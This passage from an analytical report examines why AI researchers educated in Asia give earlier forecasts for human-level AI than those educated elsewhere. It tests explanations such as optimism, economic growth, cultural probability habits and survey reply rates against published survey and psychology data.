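If everyone's expected wait halves, the gap in years between the groups also halves, but the ratio of their waits stays the same. If one group moves towards the other, both the gap and the ratio fall. The table therefore gives both measures, along with the wait for all respondents. All waits are in years from the survey, and "about" marks estimates made from the published figures.

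| Round | All respondents | Comparison | Asia | Other group | Gap in years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | North America, group dates | 30 | 74 | 44 | 2.5 |
| 2016 | 45 | North America, regression | about 32 | about 93 | about 61 | 2.9 |
| 2016 | 45 | All other regions combined | 30 | about 54 | about 24 | about 1.8 |
| 2019 | 41 | North America, regression | about 42 | about 67 | about 25 | 1.6 |
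| 2022 | 37 | North America | not given | not given | significant, size not given | not given |
| 2023 | 24 | All other regions combined | about 18 | about 29 | 11 | about 1.6 |
| 2024 | 18 | None available | – | – | – | – |

The 2016 regression row is the average, taken on a log scale, of the predictions for the two forms of the question. The 2016 row for all other regions comes from the same kind of calculation as the 2023 estimates, using the Asian group's date, its share of the forecasts (32%) and the date for all respondents.

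The fair comparison for 2023 is with the third row. Between 2016 and 2023, the gap between Asia and all other regions combined fell from about 24 years to 11, while the wait for all respondents fell from 45 years to 24. If both groups' waits had shortened in the same proportion as the overall wait, the gap would have been about 13 years in 2023. The ratio between the two groups' waits fell only from about 1.8 to 1.6, which is well within the error of such rough estimates. Most of the decline in years therefore came from the whole field expecting HLMI sooner.

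In calendar years, the other regions' forecasts still moved much further than Asia's. The Asian group's 50% date went from 2046 to about 2041, while the date for everyone else went from about 2070 to about 2052. If nobody had changed their predicted date, the gap would have stayed at 24 years, but the ratio would have risen from 1.8 to about 2, because the seven years that passed were a larger share of the shorter wait than of the longer one.

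The 2019 result fits this account less well. By Zhang and colleagues' method, the date for all respondents was slightly later in 2019 than in 2016, so a general shift towards earlier dates can't explain why the ratio between North America and Asia fell from 2.9 to 1.6. Either the two groups' views had converged, or the gap was smaller because of the new definition, the different fitting method or chance. If their views had converged by 2019 and stayed that way, the 2023 ratio should be clearly lower than the 2016 one when both compare Asia with all other regions, but it is only slightly lower.

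The ratio may therefore have fallen since 2016, perhaps from an initial estimate that was too high, but the surveys do not show that it fell by much. If the 2023 ratio still held in December 2024, when respondents overall expected HLMI in only 18 years, the Asian group would have expected it about eight years sooner than everyone else.

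## The view that optimism about technology explains the gap

"Optimism about AI" can mean the belief that advanced AI will be good for people or the belief that it will arrive soon. Enthusiasts often hold both beliefs, but neither implies the other. A researcher who dreads human-level AI, for example, can still expect it within ten years.

Saying that researchers who studied in Asia give early dates because they expect AI soon only restates the regional gap. An explanation has to identify a separate belief, such as hope about what AI will do or a general expectation that technology changes quickly, and show that it affects the dates they give.

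### The case for the explanation

The survey papers do not argue for this view, but a case for it could be made from public attitudes and economic growth. People in much of Asia welcome AI more than North Americans do and expect it to change their lives sooner. Rapid growth gave many of them reason to. An economy that grows by 7% a year doubles in about ten years, while one that grows by 2% takes 35. Someone who grew up in China in the 1990s or 2000s saw everyday technology change within a few years, and may have learned to expect the same of technology in general. Researchers probably absorb some of this outlook from their families and schools and keep it when they move abroad. On this view, that outlook leads them to give earlier dates for human-level AI than colleagues who grew up with slower change.

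Optimism about technology would explain why the gap remains when analysts hold citations, seniority and workplace constant, since none of those measures a person's outlook. It would also explain why the gap appears among people who left Asia years ago. But the argument assumes that researchers share the attitudes of the countries they come from and that those attitudes lead them to expect human-level AI sooner, and opinion polls can't establish either.

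### Public attitudes by country

The first premise, about the public, is mostly right. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a yearly poll by a market-research company, reports that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely than others to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks and to be excited about products that use it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI, gives more detail from the Ipsos poll of spring 2025, which covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Overall, 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said these products made them nervous. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of them were nervous. In most North American and European countries, excitement was low and nervousness was high. In China, 78% expected AI to save them time, compared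 with 56% worldwide. In the United States, 33% thought AI would make their job better, compared with 40% worldwide.

Those questions are about whether AI will be good. The poll also included a question closer to how soon human-level AI will arrive, on whether AI products will profoundly change the respondent's daily life in the next three to five years. More than 80% of respondents in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore agreed.

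Japan and India are not on that list, and Asian countries differ a good deal on other questions too. According to Stanford HAI, more than 60% of people in Japan, South Korea and India expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while about two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expect the opposite. These figures are less certain than the rest because the chart printed with them shows answers to a different question. Japan looks hopeful on the jobs question but not in a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, summarized in the same report. Over 80% of employees in India and China said they regularly use AI at work, and 85% to 90% in India said their employer supports its use. Employees in Japan, South Korea and Portugal reported the least help from employers in learning about AI.

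Attitudes can also change quickly. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Indians who were nervous about AI rose by 14 percentage points, the largest increase in any country polled, while the share who were excited rose by only two points.

Most of the 2016 survey's Asian group had studied in China or India, and at most 12 people had studied in Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia combined. Most of the group therefore studied outside the countries that make Asia look so enthusiastic. The Chinese figures are the most relevant, and they do fit the argument.

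Optimism explains the forecasts from other regions less well. Europeans are about as wary of AI as North Americans, yet in 2016 researchers who had studied in Europe expected HLMI much sooner than those who had studied in North America. If public enthusiasm led researchers to expect HLMI early, those from Latin America should expect it early too, but the surveys include too few of them to check.

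### Why polls of the public are weak evidence about researchers

AI researchers can think very differently from the people around them. Stanford HAI reports a 2024 Pew Research Center comparison of 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, whom Pew found among authors and presenters at AI conferences. Of the experts, 73% said that AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. The experts were also far more positive about AI's effect on the economy (69% against 21%) and medical care (84% against 44%).

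In Pew's survey, experts' views on jobs differed from the public's by 50 percentage points, so researchers' views can't be reliably inferred from public opinion. Expertise may make people everywhere more positive by a similar amount, which would leave Chinese researchers more positive than American ones, but only a comparison of researchers can show this. Pew's sample also doesn't isolate the views of people who grew up in the United States, because many AI experts who live there studied elsewhere.

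The experts in that comparison were more hopeful than the public, and experts also tend to predict faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, compared the panel's forecasts with the public's on 68 questions and found this pattern consistently. It could mean that hopeful people expect AI to advance sooner, but it could just as well mean that people who work on AI know more about what it can already do.

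The polls also differ from the researcher surveys in timing, population and subject. Ipsos first ran its AI poll in 2022, six years after the survey that found the 44-year gap. It polls residents of each country, while most of the researchers who had studied in Asia were working elsewhere by 2019. It asks about products that people might use within five years, which have little to do with machines that outperform humans at every task.

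### Whether researchers who studied in Asia expect better outcomes

Every ESPAI round and the 2019 survey included a question on how good or bad HLMI would be. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In their article on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace and colleagues give the median answers by region of first degree but don't say which round the answers come from.

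| Region of first degree | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% |

Researchers who studied in Asia expect somewhat better outcomes, which gives this step of the argument some support. But the differences are small, and the figures may not be fully reliable. The table they come from gives a median probability of 15% for an extremely good outcome among respondents who had thought a lot about the subject. Another table in the appendix shows that only 41% of such respondents gave that outcome more than a 10% chance. The two tables conflict if they describe the same people, because a median of 15% means at least half of them answered above 10%.

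Researchers who studied in Asia are also no less worried about the worst outcomes. When the ESPAI team asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 10% among people who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe. Earlier HLMI forecasts may account for part of that difference. One of the three versions of the question covered only the next 100 years, and someone who expects HLMI soon has more of that century left in which AI could cause such an outcome. The article does not give the regional medians for each version.

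Respondents in the 2023 round also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve, including misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control, but the team did not publish those answers by region. No regional answers on impact or concern are available from the 2024 round.

### Whether hope goes with early dates

The 2019 survey allows a direct test, because Zhang and colleagues included expectations about HLMI's impact in their full regression of forecast dates. They scored the five outcomes from 2 (extremely good) through 0 (neutral) to −2 (extremely bad), multiplied each score by the probability the respondent gave that outcome, and added the results. The typical score was 0.59, about halfway between neutral and "on balance good".

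The optimism score did not predict the forecast dates. Its coefficient was −0.028 with a standard error of 0.123, so a one-unit increase in optimism went with about a 3% shorter expected wait, but the data are consistent with anything from 24% shorter to 24% longer. If optimism explained the earlier dates, adding the score should have moved the coefficient for education in Asia towards zero, but it moved slightly further from zero, from −0.472 to −0.495.

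The full model added several other variables along with the score, so the small change can't be attributed to the score alone. In principle, the score could have narrowed the gap while another variable widened it. But the score can explain the gap only if the two groups differ on it and it affects when researchers expect human-level AI, and it doesn't seem to affect that.

For hope to explain the whole gap, even with a true effect at the strong end of the range (a coefficient of −0.27), the Asian and North American groups would have to differ by about 1.75 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The medians in the table above suggest a difference of about 0.2 points, which would shorten the Asian group's wait by about 5%, compared with the 38% reduction to be explained. The published results do not give the unit of the score. If it is a standard deviation instead of a point, the 5% would probably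 be somewhat higher, but nowhere near 38%. The calculation also combines two surveys and treats medians as averages, but the shortfall is too large for these details to matter much.

Someone who gives equal chances to paradise and extinction scores 0, the same as someone who thinks HLMI will hardly matter. If people who expect extreme outcomes of either kind also expect HLMI soon, the score would not show it. The 2019 team could check this by replacing the score with the sum of the probabilities that each person gave to the two extreme outcomes. The idea is plausible, because researchers who studied in Asia gave somewhat more probability to an extremely good outcome and, when asked directly, to extinction. However, it would explain the gap by how dramatic an event researchers expect HLMI to be, rather than by how optimistic they are.

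### Economic growth and the expectation of fast change

The 2019 test does not rule out the other kind of optimism. A researcher might have no particular hopes for AI and still expect all technology to advance quickly. Rapid economic growth is the most obvious reason more people from Asia would expect this.

There is little direct evidence for this view. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, a summary of an earlier 30-country poll, reports that the countries most excited about AI tend to be those where most people think it will benefit the economy, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. This links excitement to hopes for future growth rather than experience of past growth, and the poll surveyed the general public, not AI researchers. None of the researcher surveys asked what respondents had lived through or how fast they expect other technologies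 to develop.

The 2019 survey contains a partial test. Each respondent gave dates for HLMI and for three nearer milestones from a list of 22, such as assembling an IKEA chair, winning a hacking competition or writing a bestselling novel. If some people expect everything to happen sooner, those who gave early dates for HLMI should also have given early dates for the milestones. Zhang and colleagues found no such relationship in two comparisons, both of which allowed for some milestones being harder than others (p = 0.70 and 0.79).

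A weak relationship could have gone unnoticed because each person answered about only three milestones and the answers were noisy. A strong general expectation of fast change should still have been visible, and it would be hard to reconcile with the 2016 gap, which varied across jobs.

Economic growth also can't explain why researchers who studied in Europe gave earlier dates than those who studied in North America, because European economies have not grown faster than the American one in recent decades. At best, growth could explain why the Asian group differs from the other two.

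### AlphaGo and China's national plan

The explanations so far depend on attitudes formed over many years, but a recent event may also have impressed researchers from Asia more than others. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in Seoul. The first ESPAI round opened on 3 May, about seven weeks after the last game. Go has a far larger following in China, Japan and South Korea than in North America, and people who know how hard the game is may have found the result more striking.

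If interest in Go were the cause, though, researchers who had studied in India, where few people play it, should have been much less affected than those who had studied in China. Yet in 2016 the rest of the Asian group, most of whom had studied in India, had a 50% date only a little later than the Chinese group's. The samples are small, but they don't show the large difference this theory predicts.

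Machine-learning researchers everywhere also followed the match, and many had professional reasons not to be too impressed by it. One task in the 2022 and 2023 questionnaires is to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. Grace and colleagues tell respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. A researcher who compares those figures might take the match as evidence that machines learned slowly.

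A bigger problem for the AlphaGo explanation is that the gap was still there in 2023. By then the median respondent had worked in their area for about five years, so roughly half had started after 2017. The 2016 match would have had to affect the forecasts of people who were still students at the time, more than seven years later. Respondents had also seen much bigger news since then, including the launch of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Forecasts for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between those surveys, but the gap remained. AlphaGo may have widened the gap in 2016, which would fit the smaller estimate in 2019, but chance and the easier definition could explain that estimate just as well.

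In July 2017, China's government published a national plan for AI that aimed to lead the world by 2030, and people who studied in China after that may have picked up its ambitions. But the plan came more than a year after the first survey, so it can't have caused the original gap. If it had made researchers from China much more optimistic, the gap should have widened by 2019, but the estimated gap narrowed.

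Any explanation based on national plans also has a logical difficulty. Respondents forecast when HLMI will exist anywhere, not just in their own country. If Chinese investment brings that date forward, an American researcher who knows about the investment should also expect HLMI sooner. The plan could create a regional gap only if people who studied in China knew more about it or had more faith in it.

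Comparing each region's forecasts from before and after the March 2016 match would test whether AlphaGo helps explain the gap, but no known survey from before the match gives forecasts by region.

### Memories of failed promises

Alternatively, the North Americans might be the unusual group. Funding for AI research fell sharply in the United States and Britain in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods now called AI winters, after the field failed to deliver what its leaders had promised. Researchers who lived through them had good reason to distrust predictions that human-level AI would arrive soon, and they went on to teach the next generation. China had a much smaller AI field at the time, so fewer of its professors had experienced that disappointment.

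If personal memory of these failures made people cautious, researchers with longer careers should give later dates. Seniority made no clear difference in the 2016 or 2023 surveys. In the 2019 survey, researchers who had held their first degree for longer gave slightly earlier dates, but the difference was not statistically significant (a coefficient of −0.089, with a standard error of 0.077).

These results can't rule out much, because hardly anyone in the surveys is old enough to remember an AI winter. The typical respondent in 2016 had started working in the field around 2010, some two decades after the second AI winter began. Most of them had seen AI succeed. Grace and colleagues report that 67% of respondents in 2016 thought progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and only 10% thought it had been faster in the first half. The majority was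 smaller but still large in 2022 (56% against 18%) and 2023 (60% against 17%).

If students learn caution from their teachers, it would affect junior and senior researchers alike, so this caution would not show up as an effect of seniority. A better test would compare senior and junior researchers within North America, because an average over all regions could hide an effect that exists only there. None of the survey teams has published that comparison.

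The theory of inherited caution also has a problem, because many researchers who took a first degree in Asia went on to study or work in North America, often under the same professors as their American colleagues. If those professors passed on their doubts about AI, they should have passed them on to both groups. The theory therefore requires that students form their expectations before graduate school, or that people who grew up in North America hear about AI's failures from somewhere other than their supervisors. Britain also went through the AI winters, which makes it harder to explain why researchers who studied in Europe gave earlier dates than those who studied in North America.

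Japan would be a useful test of both the growth and disappointment theories. Its economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s, and its Fifth Generation project, a national computing programme of the 1980s, fell well short of its goals for AI. On either theory, researchers who studied in Japan should answer more like North Americans than like their colleagues from China. The 2016 survey included too few of them to tell, and the 2023 team did not break down its much larger Asian group by country.

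## The view that cultures differ in judging change and stating probabilities

Researchers who studied in Asia might give earlier dates without being more hopeful about AI. The regional gap could be a real difference of opinion about the future if people raised in different cultures expect different amounts of change in general. Or they may expect much the same future but put different numbers on it, in which case the gap comes partly from the questionnaire. Psychologists have studied both possibilities since the 1970s, mostly by comparing university students in Asia with students in North America or Britain.

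### Whether people in China expect more change

*Culture, Change, and Prediction* (Ji, Nisbett and Su, 2001) provides the most favourable evidence for this view, from five studies with students at Beijing University and the University of Michigan. Ji, Nisbett and Su argue that Chinese traditions treat the world as always changing, often from one extreme to its opposite, while Western traditions treat it as stable or as moving in a straight line. Their argument is part of a wider theory about East Asian and Western habits of thought that Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001) set out in *Culture and Systems of Thought*.

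In the first study, 63 Chinese and 56 American students read four short scenarios and gave the probability of a change in each.

| Change | Chinese students | American students |
|---|---|---|
| A couple at university break up after graduation | 60% | 40% |
| Two children who fight at kindergarten become lovers some day | 66% | 53% |
| A student from a poor family becomes rich | 43% | 22% |
| A school chess champion loses to his strongest opponent | 53% | 29% |

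The Chinese answers were 14 to 23 percentage points higher. Human-level AI would be a far bigger change than any of these. If this tendency extends to technology, people raised in China should expect human-level AI sooner.

However, students estimated only the probability of a change, never the probability that things would stay the same. The study therefore can't distinguish a student who expects a lot of change from one who tends to write down large percentages.

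### Whether they expect trends to continue

The next two studies don't have that problem, and their results suggest that Chinese respondents would give later dates. In one, 63 Chinese and 48 American students looked at 12 graphs, each showing three points of a trend such as the growth rate of the world economy. For each graph, they divided 100% among the chances that the trend would go up, go down or stay level, so nobody could give all three a high probability. On all 12 graphs, the Americans gave a higher probability than the Chinese that the trend would continue, while the Chinese gave more weight to a reversal.

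In the other, 58 Chinese and 75 American students marked where they thought the next two points on the same graphs would fall. The Americans mostly extended the line, while the Chinese departed from it, especially at the second point, and more of them drew at least one reversal. The students didn't state any percentages, so a habit of stating large ones can't explain the result.

The two groups differed most when a trend was accelerating, and most of the 2016 respondents thought progress in their own area was accelerating. A researcher who expects accelerating trends to slow down or reverse should give a later date for HLMI than one who expects the acceleration to continue. On this evidence, researchers who studied in China should have given later dates than their American colleagues, but the dates they gave in 2016 were 48 years earlier.

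According to the paper's abstract, Chinese students more often predicted "change in the direction of change", meaning that a rising trend turns down or a falling one turns up. The phrase is easy to misread as faster progress.

The results from the four scenarios are more relevant to AI if respondents picture HLMI as a break with the present, and the results from the graphs are more relevant if they picture it as the end point of a trend. Researchers who follow benchmark results from year to year probably have a trend in mind. But the theory could have explained either early or late dates, so the early dates given by researchers educated in Asia offer it little support.

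The fourth study also separates expecting change from expecting improvement. When 181 Chinese and 140 American students chose the line that best described their happiness over a lifetime, the Chinese students more often chose one that bends. For example, 22% of them picked a particular U-shaped line, compared with 12% of the Americans. But Ji and colleagues found no difference in how often the two groups chose lines that end higher than they start.

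### Optimism about one's own future

In *Cultural Variation in Unrealistic Optimism*, Heine and Lehman (1995) compared Japanese students with Canadian students of European descent on the belief that good things are more likely, and bad things less likely, to happen to oneself than to similar people. The first study asked 196 Japanese and 90 Canadians about 15 events, such as owning a home or getting skin cancer. Some students estimated the chance that each event would happen to them, and others estimated the chance for the average student of their sex at their university. In the second study, 105 Japanese and 110 Canadians made both estimates for 20 bad events.

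| Events | Canadians: self | Canadians: average student | Japanese: self | Japanese: average student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good events (first study) | 67.6% | 52.8% | 47.1% | 43.5% |
| Bad events (first study) | 18.1% | 25.3% | 20.7% | 20.4% |
| Bad events that threaten the individual (second study) | 22.7% | 30.1% | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| Bad events that threaten relationships (second study) | 16.2% | 20.6% | 32.0% | 13.2% |

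The Canadians thought they were luckier than their peers on every measure in the table. The Japanese showed no significant bias on these measures in the first study, but in the second they expected more misfortune for themselves than for the average student.

This kind of optimism doesn't apply directly to HLMI, which would arrive for everyone at once. If respondents think of HLMI as something good that will happen to them, the lower Japanese figures for good events imply later dates. The estimates for the average student are closer to a forecast about the world, and there the Japanese gave lower probabilities in all four rows, for good and bad events alike, which also implies later dates. The Japanese gave clearly higher figures only for misfortunes that would happen to them personally, so these results would predict early dates from Japan only if respondents there saw HLMI mainly as a personal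 misfortune.

The table is also evidence against a general East Asian habit of stating high probabilities. The Chinese students in the scenario study gave higher figures than the Americans, but the Japanese students often gave lower figures than the Canadians.

### Overconfidence in China, Japan and the United States

Research on how people from different cultures state probabilities began in the 1960s, when the psychologist Lawrence Phillips happened to notice that Asian students in his American experiments answered differently from the others. He later studied the difference with George Wright in Britain, Hong Kong, Indonesia and Malaysia. *Cultural differences in probabilistic thinking* (Wright, Phillips and colleagues, 1978) found that when students estimated how likely their answers to general-knowledge questions were to be right, British students gave less extreme probabilities than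 Asian students. The British students' probabilities were also closer to the share of answers that were right.

Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989), in *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, extended the comparison to China, Japan and the United States. They gave general-knowledge questions to 62 people in Beijing, most of them psychology students, and to 44 students in Michigan and 92 in Hokkaido. Each question, such as whether potatoes grow best in cool or warm climates, had two answers to choose from. Respondents picked one and stated a probability from 50% to 100% that they were right. Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the share of correct answers.

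Median overconfidence was 13.4 percentage points in the Chinese group, 8.4 in the Japanese and 7.2 in the American. The Chinese figure was significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The Chinese group said they were completely certain of almost half of their answers, and about 83% of those answers were right. But they were better than the Americans at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones, and the three groups' probabilities were about equally accurate overall.

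In another study, Yates and colleagues used the same format as the fixed-probabilities question in the AI surveys. They gave 60 Chinese and 54 American students seven probabilities from 1% to 99% and asked for the value matching each one, for quantities such as the area of Australia or the temperature in a city a few days later. If the students had judged their own uncertainty correctly, the true value would have fallen outside their 1%-to-99% range only 2% of the time. It fell outside about 56% of the time for the Chinese students and 48% for the Americans.

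Yates and colleagues found no sign that the cultural difference disappears for future events, as an earlier British and Asian comparison had suggested it might. Both groups did better on future quantities than on existing ones, but the true value still fell outside the range 53% of the time for the Chinese and 41% for the Americans.

*Cultural Differences in Overconfidence* (Moore, Dev and Goncharova, 2018) compared people from individualistic cultures with people from collectivistic ones, which psychologists usually take to include China and India. People from collectivistic cultures were more prone to overprecision, which is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. The groups did not differ systematically in how much they overestimated their performance or their rank among others.

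### Why overconfidence need not move the 50% date

Overconfidence makes a forecaster's probability distribution too narrow, but it doesn't necessarily shift the midpoint. For example, one researcher might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years, a 50% chance within 40 years and a 90% chance within 100 years. A more confident colleague might put the 10% and 90% dates at 25 and 65 years but still give a 50% chance within 40 years.

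When the question fixes the years and asks for probabilities, overconfidence pushes probabilities above 50% up and those below 50% down. The median answers to this form in 2016 were 1%, 10% and 30%, all below 50%, so a more overconfident respondent with the same view might give roughly 0%, 4% and 22%. These answers look more sceptical, but the gamma curve that fits them is also steeper. It reaches 50% a little over 60 years away, about where the curve for the original answers does.

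Averaging a group's curves doesn't necessarily change this either. In the earlier two-person example, the averaged curve crossed 50% at about 26 years, and it still does if both people keep the same 50% dates but have much narrower curves (k = 4). In other groups, overconfidence could shift the date somewhat, but it doesn't inherently tend to make the date earlier.

Overconfidence in a region doesn't always mean that people there state high probabilities. Stankov and Lee (2014), in *Overconfidence across world regions*, used samples from 33 nations and found that world regions differed more in their scores on a cognitive test than in their confidence about their answers, so the regions with lower scores were more overconfident. This can't explain the results from Beijing, where the Chinese group answered at least as many questions correctly as the Americans. *Overconfidence is universal?*,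 which covers four populations, reports that overconfidence also varies with the subject, people's knowledge of the task and the incentives. People who are overconfident about one subject may therefore be more careful about machine learning.

### A habit of stating higher probabilities

A habit of adding to every probability would affect the 50% date much more than overconfidence does. Suppose two respondents have the same expectations and answer the fixed-years question, but one adds 15 percentage points to each answer. That is near the low end of the differences between Chinese and American students in the four scenarios. The years below are from the 2019 survey.

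| Respondent | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the habit | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40 years |
| With the habit | 25% | 45% | 75% | 25 years |

The dates come from drawing straight lines between each respondent's answers. After year 20, both respondents' lines rise by one percentage point a year. At year 20, the respondent without the habit is 20 points short of 50% and the respondent with it is five points short, so the habit makes the date 15 years earlier.

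The fixed-probabilities question asks respondents how many years it will take to reach a given probability, such as 50%. A habit of writing down large percentages can't affect the answer, so two people who differ only in that habit could both answer 40 years. If the habit causes the regional gap, the gap should be wide among people who were given a number of years and asked for a probability, and small or absent among those asked the fixed-probabilities question. The published regional results combine answers to both questions, so they can't confirm this.

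The second respondent might understand percentages differently rather than inflate answers, using "50%" for the degree of belief that the first would call 35%. Because the first respondent's line reaches 35% at 25 years, the second would answer 25 years under either form. An equal gap under both forms would therefore be evidence against a habit of writing large numbers, but not against a different understanding of percentages.

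The habit would also have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. About half of the respondents answered each form of the question, so if the gap existed only in the fixed-years form, the ratio of expected waiting times there would have to be roughly the square of the overall ratio. Researchers from North America would have to expect a wait about eight times as long as those from Asia to match the 2016 regression, and about 2.6 times as long to match 2019. The ratio in the example is only 1.6. On a log scale, that is less than a quarter of the effect needed for 2016 and about half of that needed for 2019. Adding 15 percentage points to the median fixed-years answers of 2016 has an even smaller effect, shortening the fitted wait for a 50% chance from about 61 years to 47, a ratio of 1.3.

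In the AI surveys, researchers who studied in Asia gave a higher median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster. This fits a habit of stating higher probabilities, though their earlier dates for HLMI may explain part of it. The job forecasts fit less well. Such a habit should make every date earlier, but the Asian and North American groups gave nearly the same forecast for truck drivers.

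Respondents might also adjust their answers to make a good impression. Heine and Lehman thought this unlikely for their Japanese students. They cite two comparisons, one of them their own, that used a standard questionnaire for detecting such answers. Neither found a difference between Asian and Western respondents.

### The language of the survey

The published questionnaires of the AI surveys are in English, a second language for many respondents who studied in Asia. This could affect their answers if they understood probabilities differently in English or missed part of the definition of HLMI.

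The evidence suggests that language does not explain the differences in how groups state probabilities. According to Yates and colleagues, Wright and Phillips found greater overconfidence in their Asian groups whether they asked the questions in English or in the respondents' own languages. Wright, Phillips and colleagues also tested whether vocabulary could explain the difference, but neither the number of probability expressions in Indonesian nor the ability of Malay respondents to tell English ones apart predicted it. The HLMI questions also ask for numbers rather than phrases such as "likely" or "almost certain", so there is less to misunderstand.

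Misreading the definition is harder to rule out. A respondent who reads quickly in a second language might miss "every" or "more cheaply" and forecast something easier than HLMI. But native speakers can skim too, and many respondents may have done so in 2019.

The regional pattern doesn't fit a language problem well either. Indian universities usually teach computer science in English, yet the 2016 Asian respondents from outside China, most of them from India, gave dates almost as early as the Chinese respondents did. Language also can't easily explain why the Asian and North American groups agreed much less about retail salespeople than about truck drivers, since both job titles are easy to understand.

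### Applying the student studies to AI researchers

None of these studies covered AI forecasts, and most of their participants were students with no special knowledge of the subjects they judged. Several are old. Yates and colleagues suggest that the Chinese results might reflect the demands of Chinese society at the time more than Chinese culture. Technologically oriented societies may put more value on precise probabilities, which would explain why the Japanese students resembled the Americans. If that is right, Beijing students of the 1980s are a poor guide to machine-learning researchers who studied in China two or three decades later.

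Most of the AI researchers who took a first degree in Asia had left the continent by 2019, and it is unclear whether cultural habits of judgement survive a move. Guo, Ji and colleagues, in *Culture, temporal focus, and values of the past and the future*, found that European Canadians put more monetary value on a future event than on an identical past one. Chinese people and Chinese Canadians did the opposite, which suggests that some habits persist. Heine and Lehman's optimism study hints that such habits can fade. It excluded most of the students at a Canadian university from the main comparison, largely because of their birthplace or ancestry, and found that they were just as optimistic about their own futures as the students of European descent. Neither result is about forecasts of technology, and the excluded students came from many backgrounds.

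The studies also cover only some of the countries in the surveys' Asian group. Most concern China or Japan, and Chinese and Japanese participants differed from each other in overconfidence about as much as Chinese and American participants did. India, the second-largest source of respondents in the 2016 Asian group, is largely missing. A theory about East Asian thought would need a separate explanation for the early dates given by respondents from India.

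Most of this research also treats Europeans and North Americans as a single Western group, so it doesn't explain why their forecasts differed in 2016. There is some evidence that confidence differs within the West. In a 1981 study that Yates and colleagues cite, 93% of American drivers rated themselves more skilful than the median driver in the room, compared with 69% of Swedish drivers. But it is not obvious why people who rate their own driving more highly would expect human-level AI later.

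## The view that the gap comes from who was sampled and who replied

The survey teams invited only researchers who had published at a few leading venues, and no more than about a fifth of them replied to any one survey. If the people who replied are unusual in different ways in each region, a gap could appear even if researchers from Asia and North America as a whole expect HLMI at about the same time.

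Sampling and replies could have produced the gap in three ways. Researchers from one region may have replied less often than those from another. Within a region, people who expect HLMI soon may have replied more readily than people who expect it late. Or the researchers who publish at these venues may not be typical of those their region educates. Uneven reply rates matter least, although the survey teams measured them most carefully.

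### Reply rates by region

A low reply rate in one region can't create a gap by itself, because the analysts calculate each region's date from that region's respondents alone. If half of the 68 people in the 2016 Asian group had ignored the survey for reasons unrelated to their forecasts, the group's date would be based on 34 people. It would be less precise, but no more likely to be too early than too late.

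To compare those who replied in 2016 with those who did not, Grace and colleagues searched academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar for details of the respondents and of 399 randomly chosen authors who had not replied. Of the respondents, 30.5% had studied in Asia, compared with 34.3% of the non-respondents (p = 0.28). For North America, the shares were 25.4% and 22.1% (p = 0.31). Neither difference is statistically significant.

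These shares imply a lower reply rate for authors who had studied in Asia than for those who had studied in North America. Of every 1,000 authors invited, 210 replied, and about 64 of those had studied in Asia. Of the 790 who did not reply, about 271 had studied there. Asia's reply rate was therefore 64 out of 335 invited authors, or about 19%. The same calculation gives about 23% for North America.

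Two problems make these rates less certain. The team could not find where 8.4% of respondents and 12.5% of non-respondents had studied. Depending on how many of them studied in Asia, the true reply rate for Asia could be from 15% to 23%. The check also includes 406 respondents, while the paper's text reports 352. Using 406 raises the rates to about 23% for Asia and 28% for North America but leaves their ratio almost unchanged.

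Later checks also found that people who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply. The table gives the results, with reply rates calculated from the published figures.

| Survey | Overall reply rate | Share of respondents who studied in Asia | Share of non-respondents who studied in Asia | Reply rate, Asia | Reply rate, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 30.5% | 34.3% | about 19% | about 23% (North America) |
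| 2019, new respondents | 20% | 39% | 43% | about 18% | about 21% (North America) |
| 2019, 2016 respondents asked again | 24% | 14% | 29% | about 13% | about 32% (North America) |
| 2023 | 15% | about 39% | about 48% | about 13% | about 17% (all other regions) |

Zhang and colleagues compared the new respondents of 2019 with a random sample of 446 non-respondents. The four-point difference in the share from Asia was not statistically significant, but it was almost the same as in 2016, so there is probably a small difference in willingness to reply.

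In their article on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace and colleagues write that "people in Asia" were 84% as likely to reply in 2023 as the invited authors overall. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its survey methods, the leader of the surveys applies this figure to people who took their first degree in Asia, and the table does the same, though the phrase could also refer to where people live. The article gives no such comparison for 2022, when 17% of those invited replied. The news report that gives the 10% reply rate for 2024 doesn't break it down by region.

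AI Impacts concludes that a survey without this bias would have given an earlier overall date, because people who expected HLMI sooner replied less often. Rough estimates for 2023 put a 50% chance of HLMI 18 years away for the Asian group and 29 years away for everyone else. With those figures, giving each region its proper weight would bring the overall date forward by less than a year and would not change either region's date.

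### The 2016 respondents who answered again

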